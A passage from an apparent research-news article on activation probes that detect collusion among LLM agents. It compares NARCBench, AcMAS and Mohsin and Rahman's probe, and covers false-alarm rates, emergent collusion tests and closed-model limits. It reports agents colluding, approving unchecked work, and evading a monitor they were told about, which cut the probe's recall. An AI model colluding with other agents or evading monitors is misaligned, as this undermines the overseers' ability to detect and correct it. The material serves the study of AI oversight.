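| Measure how much the public discussion reveals | Researchers blame text monitors for missing evidence that was never there |
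| Train a goal into the weights and give no instruction | The detector works only on instructed agents |
| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with enough honest cases | A good AUROC hides an impractical alarm |
| Set thresholds using new wordings and new tasks | The real false-alarm rate is higher than the promised one |

The last check matters even for a probe that ranks agents well. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the hard-negative probe from committees to code reviews, its AUROC was 0.994, but its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5%. Moving from code reviews to committees raised it to 4%.

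Anyone who can record a model's activations can usually read its prompt too, and reading the prompt is a simpler way to find an instruction to collude than using a probe to detect it. Such a probe is more useful if the prompt is unavailable for privacy reasons, or if the goal of colluding came from training.

By early December 2026, neither Rose's team nor Xu's appeared to have published a reply to these criticisms. A revised version of the NARCBench paper does not cite Mohsin and Rahman, but it adds experiments in which the agents are not told to collude, partly to address the same weakness.

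### Collusion that nobody ordered

The added experiments gave mixed results. In one, based on Shi, Zhang and Yang's study of emergent collusion, two agents had to review each other's work, but a software bug kept them from sending enough of it to be checked properly. Rose and colleagues found that an agent approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. Sorted Concatenation detected these rounds with an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment with 0.64, while the three methods that relied only on probe scores performed at chance.

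It is unclear how much of this was collusion. A round counted even if only one agent misbehaved, although the researchers' definition requires at least two, and they acknowledge that some agents may simply have shown poor judgment. Only two of the 229 rounds contained an open statement about colluding. Mohsin and Rahman's hard-negative probe performed at chance (AUROC 0.50) on the openly collusive episodes that Shi and colleagues released, although a word-count classifier did well on them.

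Rose and colleagues also tried to recreate the message board from the Hugging Face attack. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution for others. The probe's best AUROC was 0.74, but four cases are too few for a reliable score. The probe was also trained on a different model with longer activation vectors, so the researchers had to cut off the extra numbers. There is no reason to expect the remaining positions to have the same meaning in both models.

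### Watched agents and closed models

Colluders that know about a probe can reduce its recall. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents that a monitor was examining their messages and internal states, the share of collusion attempts the probe caught fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade the monitor, the share fell to 55%. Most of the loss occurred because the probe gave all agents lower scores, including the honest ones, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. Mohsin and Rahman did not train the agents to fool the probe, which would be a harder test.

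All these results come from open models, and Mohsin and Rahman's agents had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems are thought to have. One person wrote all the scenarios and instructions in their study. Rose and colleagues found that detection improved with model size, but they tested only four models, so the pattern may not continue.

A more basic limit is that only the company offering a closed model can run probes on it. AcMAS needs a separate definition of normal behaviour for each model, and Xu and colleagues have not tested it on groups that mix models. In a marketplace with agents from several companies, each company would have to calculate scores for its own agents and share them with the operator, who could not check them independently.
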